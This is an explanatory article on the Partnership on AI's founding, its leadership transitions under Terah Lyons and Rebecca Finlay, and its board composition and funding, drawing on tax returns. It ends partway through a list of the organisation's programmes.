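# How the Partnership on AI became a staffed nonprofit under Terah Lyons and Rebecca Finlay

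## How did a group of technology companies become a nonprofit with its own staff?

The Partnership on AI (PAI), in full the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, is a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco. It brings together companies, charities, universities and media organisations, which it calls Partners, to study how artificial intelligence affects people and to recommend how developers should build and use it. Several large technology companies announced PAI in September 2016 and funded its start. Terah Lyons, a former White House adviser, led it from October 2017 to January 2021. Rebecca Finlay, who came from a Canadian research institute, has led it since. The founding companies also build the technology that PAI studies, so the main question about PAI is how independent of them it has become.

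### The 2016 announcement

The idea came from conversations among research scientists at the companies, according to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016). They had been talking for about a year, and during 2016 they began to discuss setting up a nonprofit together. On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Google's London AI company DeepMind announced the plan at IBM's Watson headquarters in New York.

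Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research lab in Redmond, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, became co-chairs. History of Information's *The Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society is Founded* calls them "interim" co-chairs, which fits a body that did not yet have a board. Conn (2016) named four other leaders: Francesca Rossi of IBM, Ralf Herbrich of Amazon, Greg Corrado of Google and Yann LeCun of Facebook. All six worked for founding companies.

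The Partnership on AI began as a group of companies, but they promised a nonprofit from the first day. In their press release, reproduced in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), they announced that they "will create a non-profit organization" with equal representation for corporate and non-corporate members on its board. They also promised to publish research under an open licence, contribute money and research resources, and share leadership with academics, user advocates and other outsiders. They did not intend the new body to lobby governments. Suleyman (2016) also used the word "non-profit" that day in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*.

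The Computing Community Consortium (2016), a group that speaks for computing researchers, used the word "consortium" for the founding companies rather than for the Partnership on AI itself. It wrote of an announcement "by a consortium consisting of Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Facebook, and IBM".

In September 2016, the companies had a plan for a nonprofit and had promised to support it for several years with a sum they did not disclose. Horvitz told Xconomy, for *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, that the nonprofit would be "fiercely independent". Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, thought the effort aimed, at least in part, to calm public fears about AI while the same companies were competing to sell it. That aim is compatible with a public-spirited one, since a company can want good practice in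 its field and also want the public to worry less.

PAI's current *Transparency and Governance* page credits its founding to "a coalition of representatives from technology companies, civil society organizations, and academic institutions". In the 2016 release, the founders are all companies, which planned to invite people from civil society and academia. The later wording fairly describes the first full board, but it implies that the civil society and academic representatives joined some months earlier than they did.

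### From plan to charity

Apple joined in late January 2017, as Vanian reported in *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group* (2017), and PAI counts it as a founding company. Six directors from outside the companies joined the board at about the same time, and PAI described the resulting board as balanced between companies and independent sectors. The directors planned to hold their first meeting on 3 February, according to Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017).

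In May PAI announced nearly two dozen new members and a first list of themes. Roman (2017), in *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course*, still called the effort "industry-led" and noted that it had no executive director. Roman also wondered how much influence groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch would have when their views might conflict with the companies' business.

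PAI was also legally formed in 2017, according to its tax returns for 2020 (Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, 2023) and 2024 (Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, 2026). Holdings' *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a profile in an online directory of nonprofits, dates the tax exemption ruling to January 2018. This date is a little less reliable than the year of formation because it comes from a directory rather than the tax agency's own letter. The profile also says PAI was "established in 2018", which seems to confuse the ruling with the founding.

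PAI's exemption falls under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which covers charities. An organisation with this status pays no federal income tax on its charitable income, and its donors can deduct their gifts. It must serve the public rather than private interests, may lobby only to a limited extent, and may not campaign for or against candidates for office. In its 2020 return, PAI described its purposes in the law's own terms, as "charitable, educational, and scientific".

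Companies that want to work together can usually form a trade association under section 501(c)(6) instead. A trade association advances the common interests of a line of business. It can lobby for its members as its main activity, and members treat their dues as a business expense, not a gift. The annual tax return has separate questions about lobbying by charities and membership dues of trade associations.

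As a 501(c)(3) charity, PAI could not become an industry lobby, even if the founding companies later changed their minds about lobbying. But a company can still give a charity large sums, and its employees can still sit on the charity's board. PAI's status is therefore much weaker evidence of who makes its decisions than of what it may not do for the companies.

### Terah Lyons and the first staff

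PAI appointed Terah Lyons to its vacant director's post in October 2017. Under President Obama, she had been a policy adviser to the US Chief Technology Officer in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. There she co-directed the Future of Artificial Intelligence Initiative and helped lead a series of government reports on AI. She also worked on policy for robotics, drones and automated vehicles. She left government in March 2017 and became a technology policy fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. PAI's description of her career when it announced her appointment didn't mention any of the founding companies.

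Lyons's first tasks were to set up a steering committee of advisers from different sectors, set priorities within each of PAI's themes, and form working groups to study and write best practices. According to Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Taps Obama Administration Tech Adviser as Director*, she was also to continue building the governance structure, which was evidently unfinished a year after the launch.

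On the same day, PAI added 21 new Partners to its existing 32. Four were companies (Accenture, Affectiva, Element AI and Nvidia), and the other 17 were nonprofits and academic bodies, including Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute. Adding these to the list that Roman printed in May gives 19 companies among 53 Partners, with Google and DeepMind counted separately. Companies therefore no longer made up most of PAI's membership when its first director arrived. However, a Partner without a board seat has far less control over PAI than one with a seat.

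Six months later, on 18 April 2018, Lyons told a US House subcommittee that PAI was "an independent organization" and "not a lobbying organization", though it hoped to be a resource for policymakers (Lyons, 2018, *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*). PAI had more than 50 members. Over 120 people from those members were contributing to its first three working groups, on labour and the economy, on safety-critical AI, and on fairness, transparency and accountability. Each group had one co-chair from a for-profit Partner and one from a nonprofit. Lyons also promised a programme to support civil society groups, because they found it harder to sustain the often unpaid work of taking part.

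In that testimony, Lyons explained that PAI would make its own determinations, to which Partners would "collectively contribute, but never individually dictate". PAI still uses almost the same sentence on its governance page. Lyons also told Congress that the Partners determined PAI's activities. Together, her statements describe independence from any single member, but not from the members as a body or from several large companies that agree.

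In early 2018 PAI also had so few staff that it could hardly act without its members. Lyons later wrote that the Partnership was "still an idea full of promise" when she started. Its tax returns support her description and show how quickly that changed.

### What the tax returns show about the payroll

Each year, US nonprofits above a certain size must file Form 990, a public return that covers their income, spending, directors and best-paid staff. An officer signs it under penalty of perjury. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a page in the news organisation's database of these returns, covers PAI for every year from 2017 to 2024. The form has one line for executive pay and another for "other salaries and wages".

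| Year | Executive pay ($m) | Other salaries and wages ($m) | Both lines ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 2019 | 0 | 4.01 | 4.01 |
| 2020 | 0 | 5.09 | 5.09 |
| 2021 | 2.27 | 2.23 | 4.50 |
| 2022 | 0.87 | 3.58 | 4.45 |
| 2023 | 0.43 | 4.25 | 4.68 |
| 2024 | 2.29 | 3.03 | 5.32 |

Neither line measures the payroll by itself, because PAI sorted people differently from year to year. In 2018 the executive line equals the pay and benefits of two people, Lyons and the chief operating officer, Samir Goswami. In 2023 it again equals those of two people, but in 2024 it is over five times as large, which must reflect a wider group rather than enormous raises. PAI reported zero on both lines for 2017, even though it listed $33,989 in pay for Lyons in the same return. That is about two months' salary at her 2018 rate, which fits a start in October.

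In its 2020 return, PAI reported the table's 2019 figure, $4.01 million, as its total staff costs for that year, including benefits. The comparable total for 2020 is $5.71 million, so staff costs grew by about 42% from 2019 to 2020, more than the table suggests.

PAI went from one director at the end of 2017 to a payroll of several million dollars in 2019. The first people to work under Lyons were Steven Adler, the chief of staff, and then Goswami, whose pay of $33,584 for 2018 suggests that he arrived late in the year. By 2019 PAI listed eight employees who earned more than $140,000, including a research scientist and a communications manager. It reported 38 employees for 2020.

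Growth stopped after that. The Partnership on AI reported 28 employees for 2024, ten fewer than in 2020, but its staff costs were almost unchanged at $5.81 million. The form counts everyone who drew a salary during the year, including people who left partway through, so the number at work on any given day was probably lower.

Hiring staff researchers was the part of Lyons's tenure that mattered most for PAI's independence. An organisation that depends on volunteers from its member companies can only work on what those volunteers will write. With researchers on its own payroll, PAI could at least start and finish a study itself, though whoever funded their salaries may still have influenced the work.

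### From Lyons to Finlay

In December 2020 PAI announced that Lyons would leave. *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* gave the date as 31 January 2021. Lyons wrote that she was stepping down "to pursue a new opportunity and to take time for personal commitments", but did not say what the opportunity was. She thought PAI had grown in three years from an experiment into "a lasting institution". Horvitz, by then chair of the board, said that a global search for a permanent successor would follow over the coming months.

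In February 2021, the board made Finlay acting executive director while the search for a permanent one continued. She had joined the board in early 2020. She was also a vice-president of CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that was itself one of PAI's Partners. Her job there covered public policy and relations with governments, and she had founded the institute's programme on AI and society. During the search, she ran a strategic planning process that narrowed PAI's work to the programmes the board thought most effective.

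The Partnership on AI announced on 26 October 2021 that Rebecca Finlay, its acting director, had been named chief executive officer, and it put out a press release the next day. Lyons's title had been executive director. In *Rebecca Finlay named as CEO*, Horvitz told Partners that the board had chosen Finlay unanimously after "an extensive international search" and that she would take over at once. PAI had nearly 100 Partners by then.

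This handover can be read as a sign of PAI's independence from its founding companies or of their continued influence. Finlay came from the nonprofit side of the board and, like Lyons, had not come to PAI from a founding company. But the board chose an insider, and its chair was Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who had co-chaired the project at its launch. Finlay's background seems to matter more for daily work, since the chief executive runs the staff, though the board hires the chief executive.

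### Who left and who stayed

Many of the best-paid people changed along with the leader. For 2020, ProPublica lists eight paid staff: Lyons, Goswami, Adler, policy director Lisa Dyer, general counsel Sheila Leunig, research scientist Carroll Wainwright, research fellow Jonathan Stray, and Alice Xiang, who led the work on fairness, transparency and accountability. The copy of the return on the Partnership on AI's own website lists only five people, but one of them, Andrea Cross, who worked on content and communications, is not on ProPublica's list, which brings the total to nine.

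Only two of the nine appear among the ten paid staff in the 2022 return. Cross is one. The other is Goswami, and his entry carries the note that he served through January 2022. The remaining eight in 2022 were:

- Finlay, and Maria Manning, the interim head of finance and operations
- Tina Park, Christine Custis, Ekaterina Klinova and Stephanie Bell, who worked on research and programmes
- Sasha Ramsaw in human resources and Caitlin Dally in partnerships

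Much of this had happened by the end of 2021. The return for that year lists Park, Custis and Klinova, but not Dyer, Xiang, Adler, Wainwright or Stray.

These lists overstate the turnover somewhat. Form 990 requires the names of officers and the highest-paid employees, so somebody can drop off the list and keep the job. Peter Lo, a communications manager, is named in the 2019 return but not in either version of the 2020 return, yet he was the press contact on the statement about Lyons's departure. Some staff also rose from lower positions. *Meet the Team*, an undated Partnership on AI staff page from Finlay's time, lists Bell as a research fellow and Aimee Bataclan as a senior communications manager. By 2024 Bell held one of the top executive posts and Bataclan was head of communications.

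The group around Finlay has changed a little less since then. Five of the ten people listed in the 2022 return also appear in the 2024 return: Finlay, Manning, Park, Bell and Dally.

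## Who controls the Partnership on AI?

Finlay answers to a board of directors, which approves her salary and PAI's strategy and decides which organisations may join as Partners. The founding companies have had seats on this board from the start, so PAI's independence depends a lot on how many seats they hold and what powers directors have.

### The rules for the board

The Partnership on AI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and not-for-profit organisations, according to the summary on its governance page. Google and DeepMind share one seat, which should pass between them each year. This stops one corporate group from having two votes.

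Directors oversee the organisation and approve its overall research plans, but they don't decide what a particular project finds or recommends. PAI says directors should not be able to dictate results, even when those results conflict with the founding companies' profits. This protects studies that staff have already started, but gives much less protection to studies that haven't begun, because directors approve the framework from which projects come.

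The board must also approve every new Partner. Each for-profit Partner makes a yearly charitable contribution, but the rules list no such payment for nonprofits.

### How the rules compare with the rosters

The table below counts the directors named in PAI's tax returns, leaving out its chief executives. The names come from ProPublica's extracted data for 2017 to 2023 and from the full return for 2024. The directors' employers come from PAI's website and press coverage.

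| Year | Company directors | Other directors | Who held the Google/DeepMind seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6 | 6 | Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind |
| 2018 | 6 | 3 | Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind |
| 2019 | 5 | 4 | Thore Graepel, DeepMind |
| 2020 | 6 | 5 | Thore Graepel, DeepMind |
| 2021 | 6 | 5 | Greg Corrado, Google |
| 2022 | 5 | 6 | Ben Coppin, DeepMind |
| 2023 | 8 | 7 | Ben Coppin, DeepMind |
| 2024 | 9 | 9 | Ben Coppin, DeepMind |

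The two sides were never more than one seat apart, except in 2018. Some of the small differences probably come from gaps in the lists. Finlay is missing from the 2020 list, although she was an outside director then, and adding her makes the split six and six. Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is on the 2018 and 2020 lists but not the 2019 one, and adding her makes the 2019 split five and five.

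The 2018 list no longer includes three outside directors from 2017: Dario Amodei, Deirdre Mulligan and Subbarao Kambhampati. If PAI left their seats empty for a while, the founding companies had two thirds of the directors then. But the list could be incomplete, so it is not good evidence that PAI broke its own rule.

The table also leaves out Frank Torres and Verity Harding, the board's secretary and treasurer from 2017 to 2019. ProPublica does not give their employers. For 2019, it lists them as officers and most of the others as directors, so they may not have had votes. If both had votes and worked for founding companies, the companies would have had an eight-to-six majority in 2017.

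The Google and DeepMind seat has hardly rotated, with someone from DeepMind holding it in seven of the eight years. For a time in 2021, PAI's website listed both Corrado and Graepel, which made seven company directors against five outsiders and Finlay, who by then worked for PAI. This was probably an overlap during the handover, since the list for that year includes Corrado but not Graepel.

Whether the board was evenly split also depends on who counts as an outsider. Amodei was one of the six outside directors on the first board while he was a research scientist at OpenAI. Campus Technology described OpenAI at the time as a nonprofit supported by Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, among others. So one of the six seats that balanced the companies went to someone from an AI developer that two of those companies supported. OpenAI returned to the board in 2023. The 2024 board splits nine to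 nine if OpenAI's director counts as a company director, and eight to ten if she counts as a nonprofit director.

### The 2022 change to the bylaws

PAI changed its bylaws in Finlay's first year as chief executive. Its announcement, *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*, is dated 18 July 2022. PAI planned to expand the board to 18 members over three years, with the option to grow further, and opened the company seats to businesses other than the founding companies. It also promised a "multistakeholder balance" between for-profit bodies and "public benefit entities", which include nonprofits, universities and public organisations.

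"Balance" is a looser word than "equal number", and a board of ten company directors and eight others could arguably meet it. The current governance page still uses "equal number", but this may be old text, because the same sentences appear in an earlier version of the page and the passage about the board still uses "Facebook" where the funding passage above it uses "Meta". But Associations Now's *Partnership AI Welcomes New Members Including 14 Nonprofits* (2017) shows that PAI was already using the looser word in 2017, when the numbers were exactly equal. PAI supplies its bylaws on request, which could settle the point.

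The expansion took two years:

- In 2022, directors joined from the BBC, the Brookings Institution and Meta, as the Partnership on AI announced in *Distinguished International Leaders in Responsible AI and Tech Equity*. Three more followed that year, including Angela Kane, a former United Nations under-secretary-general.
- In October 2023, directors joined from Intel, OpenAI and the AI Collaborative.
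- In 2024, the Partnership on AI added six directors, from the ACLU, Brown University, Capital One, the Ford Foundation, Microsoft and the University of Pretoria. It said that they completed the planned expansion.

After the expansion, the Partnership on AI's *Our Team* roster listed 18 directors. Nine worked for companies: Amazon, Apple, Capital One, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other nine came from universities, foundations, research institutes, the ACLU and the BBC.

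The founding companies held six of these 18 seats, compared with six of 12 in 2017. I think this drop from half the board to a third is their largest formal loss of control so far.

But each of them has kept its place, apart from short gaps for Amazon in 2019 and 2022. When Horvitz left the board in 2024, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, joined it. In 2025 PAI announced that Helen King of Google DeepMind and Roslyn Docktor of IBM would join as Coppin and Francesca Rossi left.

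The outside seats have changed hands much more often. Of the six organisations that supplied the first outside directors, only the ACLU and OpenAI had someone on the board at the end of 2024, and OpenAI had moved from an outside seat to a company seat. A company that always has a seat can build up experience of the board and pursue the same aims for years, but when an outside director leaves, there is usually no colleague to take over.

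### The chairs

Horvitz, of Microsoft, chaired the board until October 2023. Jerremy Holland, director of AI research at Apple, succeeded him (Partnership on AI, 2023). Two vice-chairs, Jatin Aythora of the BBC and Joelle Pineau of Meta, replaced the single vice-chair, Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation. Founding companies went from holding one of the board's two leading posts to holding two of three.

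Holland's term ended in 2026 and Aythora became chair. The new vice-chairs were Premkumar Natarajan of Capital One and Nicol Turner Lee, the founder of the AI Equity Lab. For the first time, nobody in these posts worked for a founding company, although Natarajan had first joined the board in 2020 from Amazon's Alexa AI group.

People from two founding companies chaired PAI's board for its first nine years. This matters because chairs usually shape the agenda, and PAI's chair also spoke for the board when it replaced its chief executive. However, the chair has no published power to overrule the other directors.

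### What "independent" means on the tax return

Partnership on AI's *Form 990* for 2024 lists 19 voting directors and classes 17 of them as independent. "Independent" here has a narrow meaning based on directors' financial interest in the charity, so the figure is not strong evidence that the board is free of the companies' control. Directors generally count as independent if the charity doesn't employ them, doesn't pay them more than $10,000 a year for other work, and has no reportable business dealings with them or their families.

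The form has no question about whether a director's employer gives the charity money. An Apple or Microsoft employee can therefore be independent of PAI for tax purposes while working for one of its funders. Nine of the directors in the 2024 return worked for companies, and PAI classed only two directors as not independent, so at least seven of the 17 it classed as independent were company employees.

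The return names 18 outside directors, which suggests that Finlay is the nineteenth voter. As an employee, she would also be one of the two voters who are not independent. The other may be Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, the only outside director PAI paid, though her $5,900 is below the limit. If Finlay does vote, she could break a tie between the nine company directors and the nine others, and her job and salary depend on both groups.

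PAI also has a conflict of interest policy, which requires directors to disclose any financial interest in a transaction the board is considering. This works well for a contract with a director's own firm, but it may not cover a director whose employer sells a product that PAI might criticise.

### Access Now's resignation

Despite the equal seats, one Partner left because it thought civil society had too little influence. Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned on 13 October 2020 after about a year. It had joined hoping to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights.

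Access Now wrote in its letter that it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society to play within PAI". It did not find that PAI had changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. It also complained that members' views differed too much for PAI to produce work useful to Access Now. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and firm limits on some technologies, including a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. It concluded that PAI's work could not be reconciled with these positions.

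Part of the letter's complaint is that Access Now wanted a campaign, while PAI was a forum. The claim about company behaviour is more serious, because changing that behaviour was one of the main reasons for a rights group to join. The letter does not accuse the companies of blocking or rewriting anything.

In VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), Lyons replied that changing industry practice "takes a lot of time to accomplish" and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. As evidence of progress, she pointed to Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos made with AI. She also said that PAI's work on fairness had influenced companies, but declined to name them. Joining a research contest is weak evidence that a company has changed its conduct, and nobody outside PAI could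 check the unnamed cases.

On facial recognition, Lyons said PAI decides case by case where it can have the most effect, and was not always in the best position to take a stance. It had published an educational resource on the technology instead. PAI did take a firm position against using algorithms to assess defendants before trial.

Amazon and Microsoft, among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, both had directors on PAI's board, as did the ACLU, which campaigned for bans on the technology. There is no evidence that the board discussed a ban or stopped one. Still, the case shows a limit of equal representation. When members disagree this sharply, the easiest outcome is to take no position, which favors companies that want to keep selling the technology over groups that want them to stop.

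### Baidu's entry and exit

Companies without a board seat have left too. In October 2018 the Partnership on AI admitted Baidu, the Chinese search company, as its first member from China (Partnership on AI, 2018). Lyons said any conversation about the future of AI without China was "an incomplete conversation".

Baidu left in 2020, and PAI again had no Chinese presence. According to IndiaAI, Baidu cited financial constraints but said it still shared PAI's vision and was discussing a renewal. IndiaAI also mentioned growing tension between the United States and China as context. Both explanations are plausible, and Baidu had an obvious reason to prefer the less political one. Baidu had also been paying for a membership that apparently could not lead to a board seat, since PAI did not open the company seats to non-founders until 2022.

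### Which Partners stayed

Of the 17 nonprofits and academic bodies that the Partnership on AI added in October 2017, 14 are on the membership list in its *Annual Report 2025*, some under slightly different names. A fifteenth, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, is probably there through its Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research. The two missing are Amnesty International and Doteveryone, a British think tank that has since closed.

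None of the four companies that joined at the same time is on the 2025 list. Two of them, Element AI and Affectiva, were bought by other firms, but Accenture and Nvidia are still large businesses. Baidu is also missing, while all seven founding companies are still listed.

Companies have to contribute every year, while a nonprofit can apparently stay on the list for free even if it takes little part, so nonprofits may stay without being more satisfied with PAI than companies are. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were members in 2020 but are absent from the 2025 list, as are Amnesty and Access Now. All four campaign for legal limits on technology. But the ACLU and Article 19 do similar work and have stayed, and only Access Now's letter explains a departure.

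## Who pays for the Partnership on AI?

Companies provide most of PAI's money, and foundations provide most of the rest. The founding companies started PAI with multi-year grants, and each for-profit Partner makes a yearly contribution, according to Partnership on AI. Foundations can support the whole organisation or pay for a project with agreed results, as Partnership on AI's *Our Funding* explains. PAI also accepts gifts from individuals, according to Partnership on AI's *Support PAI Today*, and it earns some rent.

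### Dues or gifts?

Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page from 2021, describes the companies' yearly payments as "charitable contributions in the form of membership dues". PAI now calls them "non-earmarked charitable contributions" on its governance page and doesn't mention dues there.

Dues often pay for benefits such as services or access to events. The part of a payment that covers benefits of real value is a purchase, not a gift. Form 990 counts dues as contributions when members pay them to support the charity rather than to get benefits, so both of PAI's descriptions can be true.

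"Non-earmarked" means that the donor can't reserve the money for a particular project. PAI treats the companies' main contributions as general operating support, which funds the organisation as a whole, to stop companies from gaining undue influence over its agenda or programmes. Amazon, for example, could not use its main contribution to fund only the projects it liked.

The Partnership on AI (PAI) applied the rule in the *Funding Disclosure* attached to one of its studies. PAI paid for the whole study, including two online meetings, and told readers that Apple contributes to its general funds.

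The rule is a real protection, but a company can still stop paying altogether, as Baidu did in 2020. PAI needs its companies to renew every year, so "dues" is a fair description in practice. Staff deciding whether to publish something harsh about a large contributor may have its next renewal in mind, even if nobody from the company mentions it.

PAI gives no scale of contributions on its funding or governance pages, so it is unclear whether a small company pays as much as Microsoft. Partnership on AI's *Meeting the Moment* (2024) lists 19 industry Partners out of 119 for 2023, and PAI received $5.86 million in contributions that year. If all of it had come from those 19 companies, the average would have been about $308,000 per company. The true average was probably lower because foundations also gave money, though the founding companies may have paid much more than the others.

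The same list puts OpenAI under civil society. If PAI used these categories to decide who pays, OpenAI owed no yearly contribution in 2023, though it was already one of the best-known AI companies.

### Income, spending and reserves

The table below uses ProPublica's data from PAI's tax returns, with net assets (what PAI owns minus what it owes) as a measure of its reserves.

| Year | Revenue ($m) | Expenses ($m) | Surplus or deficit ($m) | Net assets at year end ($m) |
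|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.45 | 0.83 | +6.63 | 6.63 |
| 2018 | 10.25 | 2.99 | +7.26 | 13.89 |
| 2019 | 6.14 | 7.25 | −1.10 | 12.78 |
| 2020 | 7.72 | 8.48 | −0.76 | 12.02 |
| 2021 | 6.02 | 8.48 | −2.46 | 9.56 |
| 2022 | 6.58 | 8.00 | −1.42 | 8.14 |
| 2023 | 6.46 | 8.00 | −1.55 | 6.59 |
| 2024 | 9.02 | 8.37 | +0.65 | 7.24 |

PAI took in $17.7 million in its first two years and spent only $3.8 million. Its spending more than doubled in 2019 as it hired staff, and its revenue has never returned to the 2018 level. Five deficits in a row, totalling about $7.3 million, used up more than half of its reserves before it ran a surplus in 2024.

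Accounting rules may explain part of this pattern. US charities must generally count an unconditional pledge as revenue in the year the donor makes it, even if the cash arrives over several years. If the founding companies pledged several years of support in 2017 and 2018, PAI's revenue would look high in those years and low afterwards. Some of the later deficits would then be planned, with PAI spending money that donors had pledged for those later years.

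The yearly totals don't separate pledges from cash, so they don't show how much of the early peak was pledged money. A simpler explanation for at least some of the peak is that PAI had very few people to spend the money on. PAI also reported $6.14 million in contributions for 2019, so it can't have counted all of its donors' future giving in advance.

Reserves matter for independence because they determine how long PAI could operate without its largest donors. At the end of 2018, its reserves would have covered nearly two years of spending at the 2019 rate, while at the end of 2024 they covered about ten months. But if much of the 2018 reserves was unpaid pledges, PAI was less secure then than the figure suggests, because it still needed the companies to pay.

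PAI spends most of its money on its own work. Of the $8 million it spent in 2023, $5.2 million went to programmes, research and policy, $1.7 million to governance and administration, and $1.1 million to developing partnerships. It also reported grants of $127,500 in 2019 and $222,869 in 2020, which may have been part of the support for civil society groups that Lyons had promised Congress. It paid no grants in 2023 or 2024.

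PAI also had $416,382 of rental income in 2020, none in 2021, and between $430,000 and $525,000 in each of the next three years. It almost certainly earns this by subletting office space. At the end of 2024, it valued all its land, buildings and equipment at $15,516, so it can't own the property, and it was holding $111,155 in security deposits. Rent made up 5.8% of revenue in 2024 and doesn't depend on donors.

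### How much comes from companies?

Partnership on AI's *Principles to Practice* (2025) reports that 80% of the organization's 2024 revenue came from companies, 14% from philanthropy and 6% from other sources. Applied to the revenue in the tax return, those shares come to about $7.2 million from companies and $1.3 million from foundations.

These revenue percentages may be wrong, because PAI's breakdown of its spending for the same year is also 80%, 14% and 6%. This could be a coincidence, or somebody could have copied one set of numbers over the other. The tax return gives some support to the revenue figures, since rent alone comes to almost 6% of revenue and fits the "other" category. It matches the spending figures less well, since programmes were 76% of expenses, not 80%.

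PAI's 2024 return also divides its $8,378,072 of contributions into $5,000,000 and $3,378,072. These are probably membership dues and other gifts, which Form 990 lists on separate lines, but it is unclear which is which, so neither amount can be used as the companies' share. Knowing might not help much, because if companies did give $7.2 million, they gave more than either amount, and some of their money must be on both lines.

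Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) puts corporate money at 53% of 2025 revenue and philanthropy at 47%. If both years' figures are right, PAI went from relying mostly on companies to relying almost equally on companies and foundations within a year.

This would be the largest change in PAI's funding since it began, but one year of data doesn't establish a trend. The report gives percentages without a total, so companies may have given less, foundations may have given more, or both. Foundation funding also tends to vary from year to year, since PAI may count a three-year grant entirely in its first year.

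"Philanthropy" is also not always separate from business. Google.org (Google's charitable arm) and the MetLife Foundation are both on the 2025 list of Partners, though the list doesn't show whether they gave money. If they did, PAI could reasonably count the money as philanthropy, but a grant from Google.org would do little to make PAI independent of Google.

### The public support test

US tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations, which face stricter rules. A charity can qualify as public if at least a third of its support over five years came from the public. Each donor's gifts count toward that third only up to 2% of the charity's total support, but gifts from government bodies and other publicly supported charities count in full.

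PAI's total support from 2020 to 2024 was $35.04 million, of which $33.35 million was gifts. The 2% limit was therefore about $0.70 million per donor. Donors who gave more than this exceeded it by $14.99 million in total. Taking that excess away from the gifts leaves $18.36 million of public support:

18.36 ÷ 35.04 = 52.39%

PAI passed comfortably, with a result slightly better than the 50.41% in the previous year's return. The calculation also shows how much PAI relies on large donors. Donors above the limit gave $0.70 million each, plus a combined excess of $14.99 million. That is 47% of all gifts if there was only one such donor, and about 58% if there were six.

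The test treats companies and private foundations the same, so it can't show how much of this came from companies. The MacArthur Foundation gave PAI grants of $800,000 and $750,000 during these five years. If PAI counted both in full, MacArthur was about $0.85 million over the limit, so at least some of the excess was foundation money. The other $14.1 million probably came largely from the founding companies, given the 80% corporate share that PAI reported for 2024, but the return doesn't list the donors.

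Passing the test is also weak evidence that a charity is independent of an industry. A charity that got all its money in equal amounts from 17 technology companies would pass with 34%.

### Foundation grants

MacArthur is the foundation whose support for PAI is easiest to follow. MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* lists five grants, worth $3.3 million in total:

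| Year | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1,000,000 | 2 years | General operations |
| 2019 | $5,000 | 1 month | An event on AI ethics at a research conference |
| 2020 | $800,000 | 2 years 6 months | General operations |
| 2022 | $750,000 | 3 years | General operations |
| 2025 | $750,000 | 3 years 2 months | General operations |

MacArthur's four large grants are similar in size, but each has lasted longer than the one before. Its support has therefore fallen from $500,000 a year to about $237,000, which is less than 3% of PAI's spending in 2024. The grants are as free of conditions as the companies' contributions, but too small to replace them.

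An older version of the governance page also lists the Ford, Knight and Sloan foundations, Luminate Group and Pivotal Ventures as funders, but gives no amounts. MacArthur and Ford have both had employees on the board, so foundations as well as companies have both funded PAI and helped govern it. Foundations, however, don't sell the technology that PAI studies.

Partnership on AI (2026) announced that it received $500,000 in May 2026 from Humanity AI, a group of foundations that plans to spend $500 million over five years. PAI linked the money to its work on how workers can influence AI, how people can tell what is real, and how to assess new technologies such as AI agents early in their development.

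The grant equals about 6% of PAI's 2024 spending. It diversifies PAI's funding less than a grant from an unconnected funder would, because Humanity AI's founders include MacArthur and Ford, as well as two PAI Partners, the Mozilla Foundation and Omidyar Network.

### Microsoft's gift for an advisory council

Partnership on AI (2024) announced the SAIGE Fund on 4 December 2024. Microsoft established it with a gift in honour of Eric Horvitz, PAI's first chair. The announcement gives no amount. The money was to help form an international group of experts who would advise PAI on new topics and the state of AI safety, and "inform PAI’s agenda-setting and impact".

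Microsoft gave this money for a named purpose, so it doesn't fit PAI's funding page, which describes corporate contributions as general operating support, with no exceptions. The rule on PAI's governance page is looser and covers only "primary corporate funding". If Microsoft gave this money on top of its yearly contribution, PAI could say that it kept to that rule.

But the gift fits badly with the rule's purpose, because a founding company with a board seat paid to set up a body that helps shape PAI's agenda.

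How much this matters depends mostly on who chooses the experts. Nothing in the announcement gives Microsoft a say over the members or their advice. PAI launched the group as the SAIGE Council on 29 October 2025, according to *Workstream*, PAI's list of announcements. At the launch, PAI described the council as an internal adviser that would hold its work to "the highest standards of independence and rigor".

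A council of respected outside researchers could make PAI more willing to criticise companies, including Microsoft. The council would be better able to do this if PAI had paid for it from its general funds.

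## What did it work on under each leader, and what changed?

When Terah Lyons left in January 2021, PAI had five programmes. Lyons and Horvitz named their main results when they announced the departure:

- Fairness, transparency and accountability had produced a report on risk-assessment tools in criminal justice, and research on risk scores during the COVID-19 pandemic and on diversity in the AI industry.
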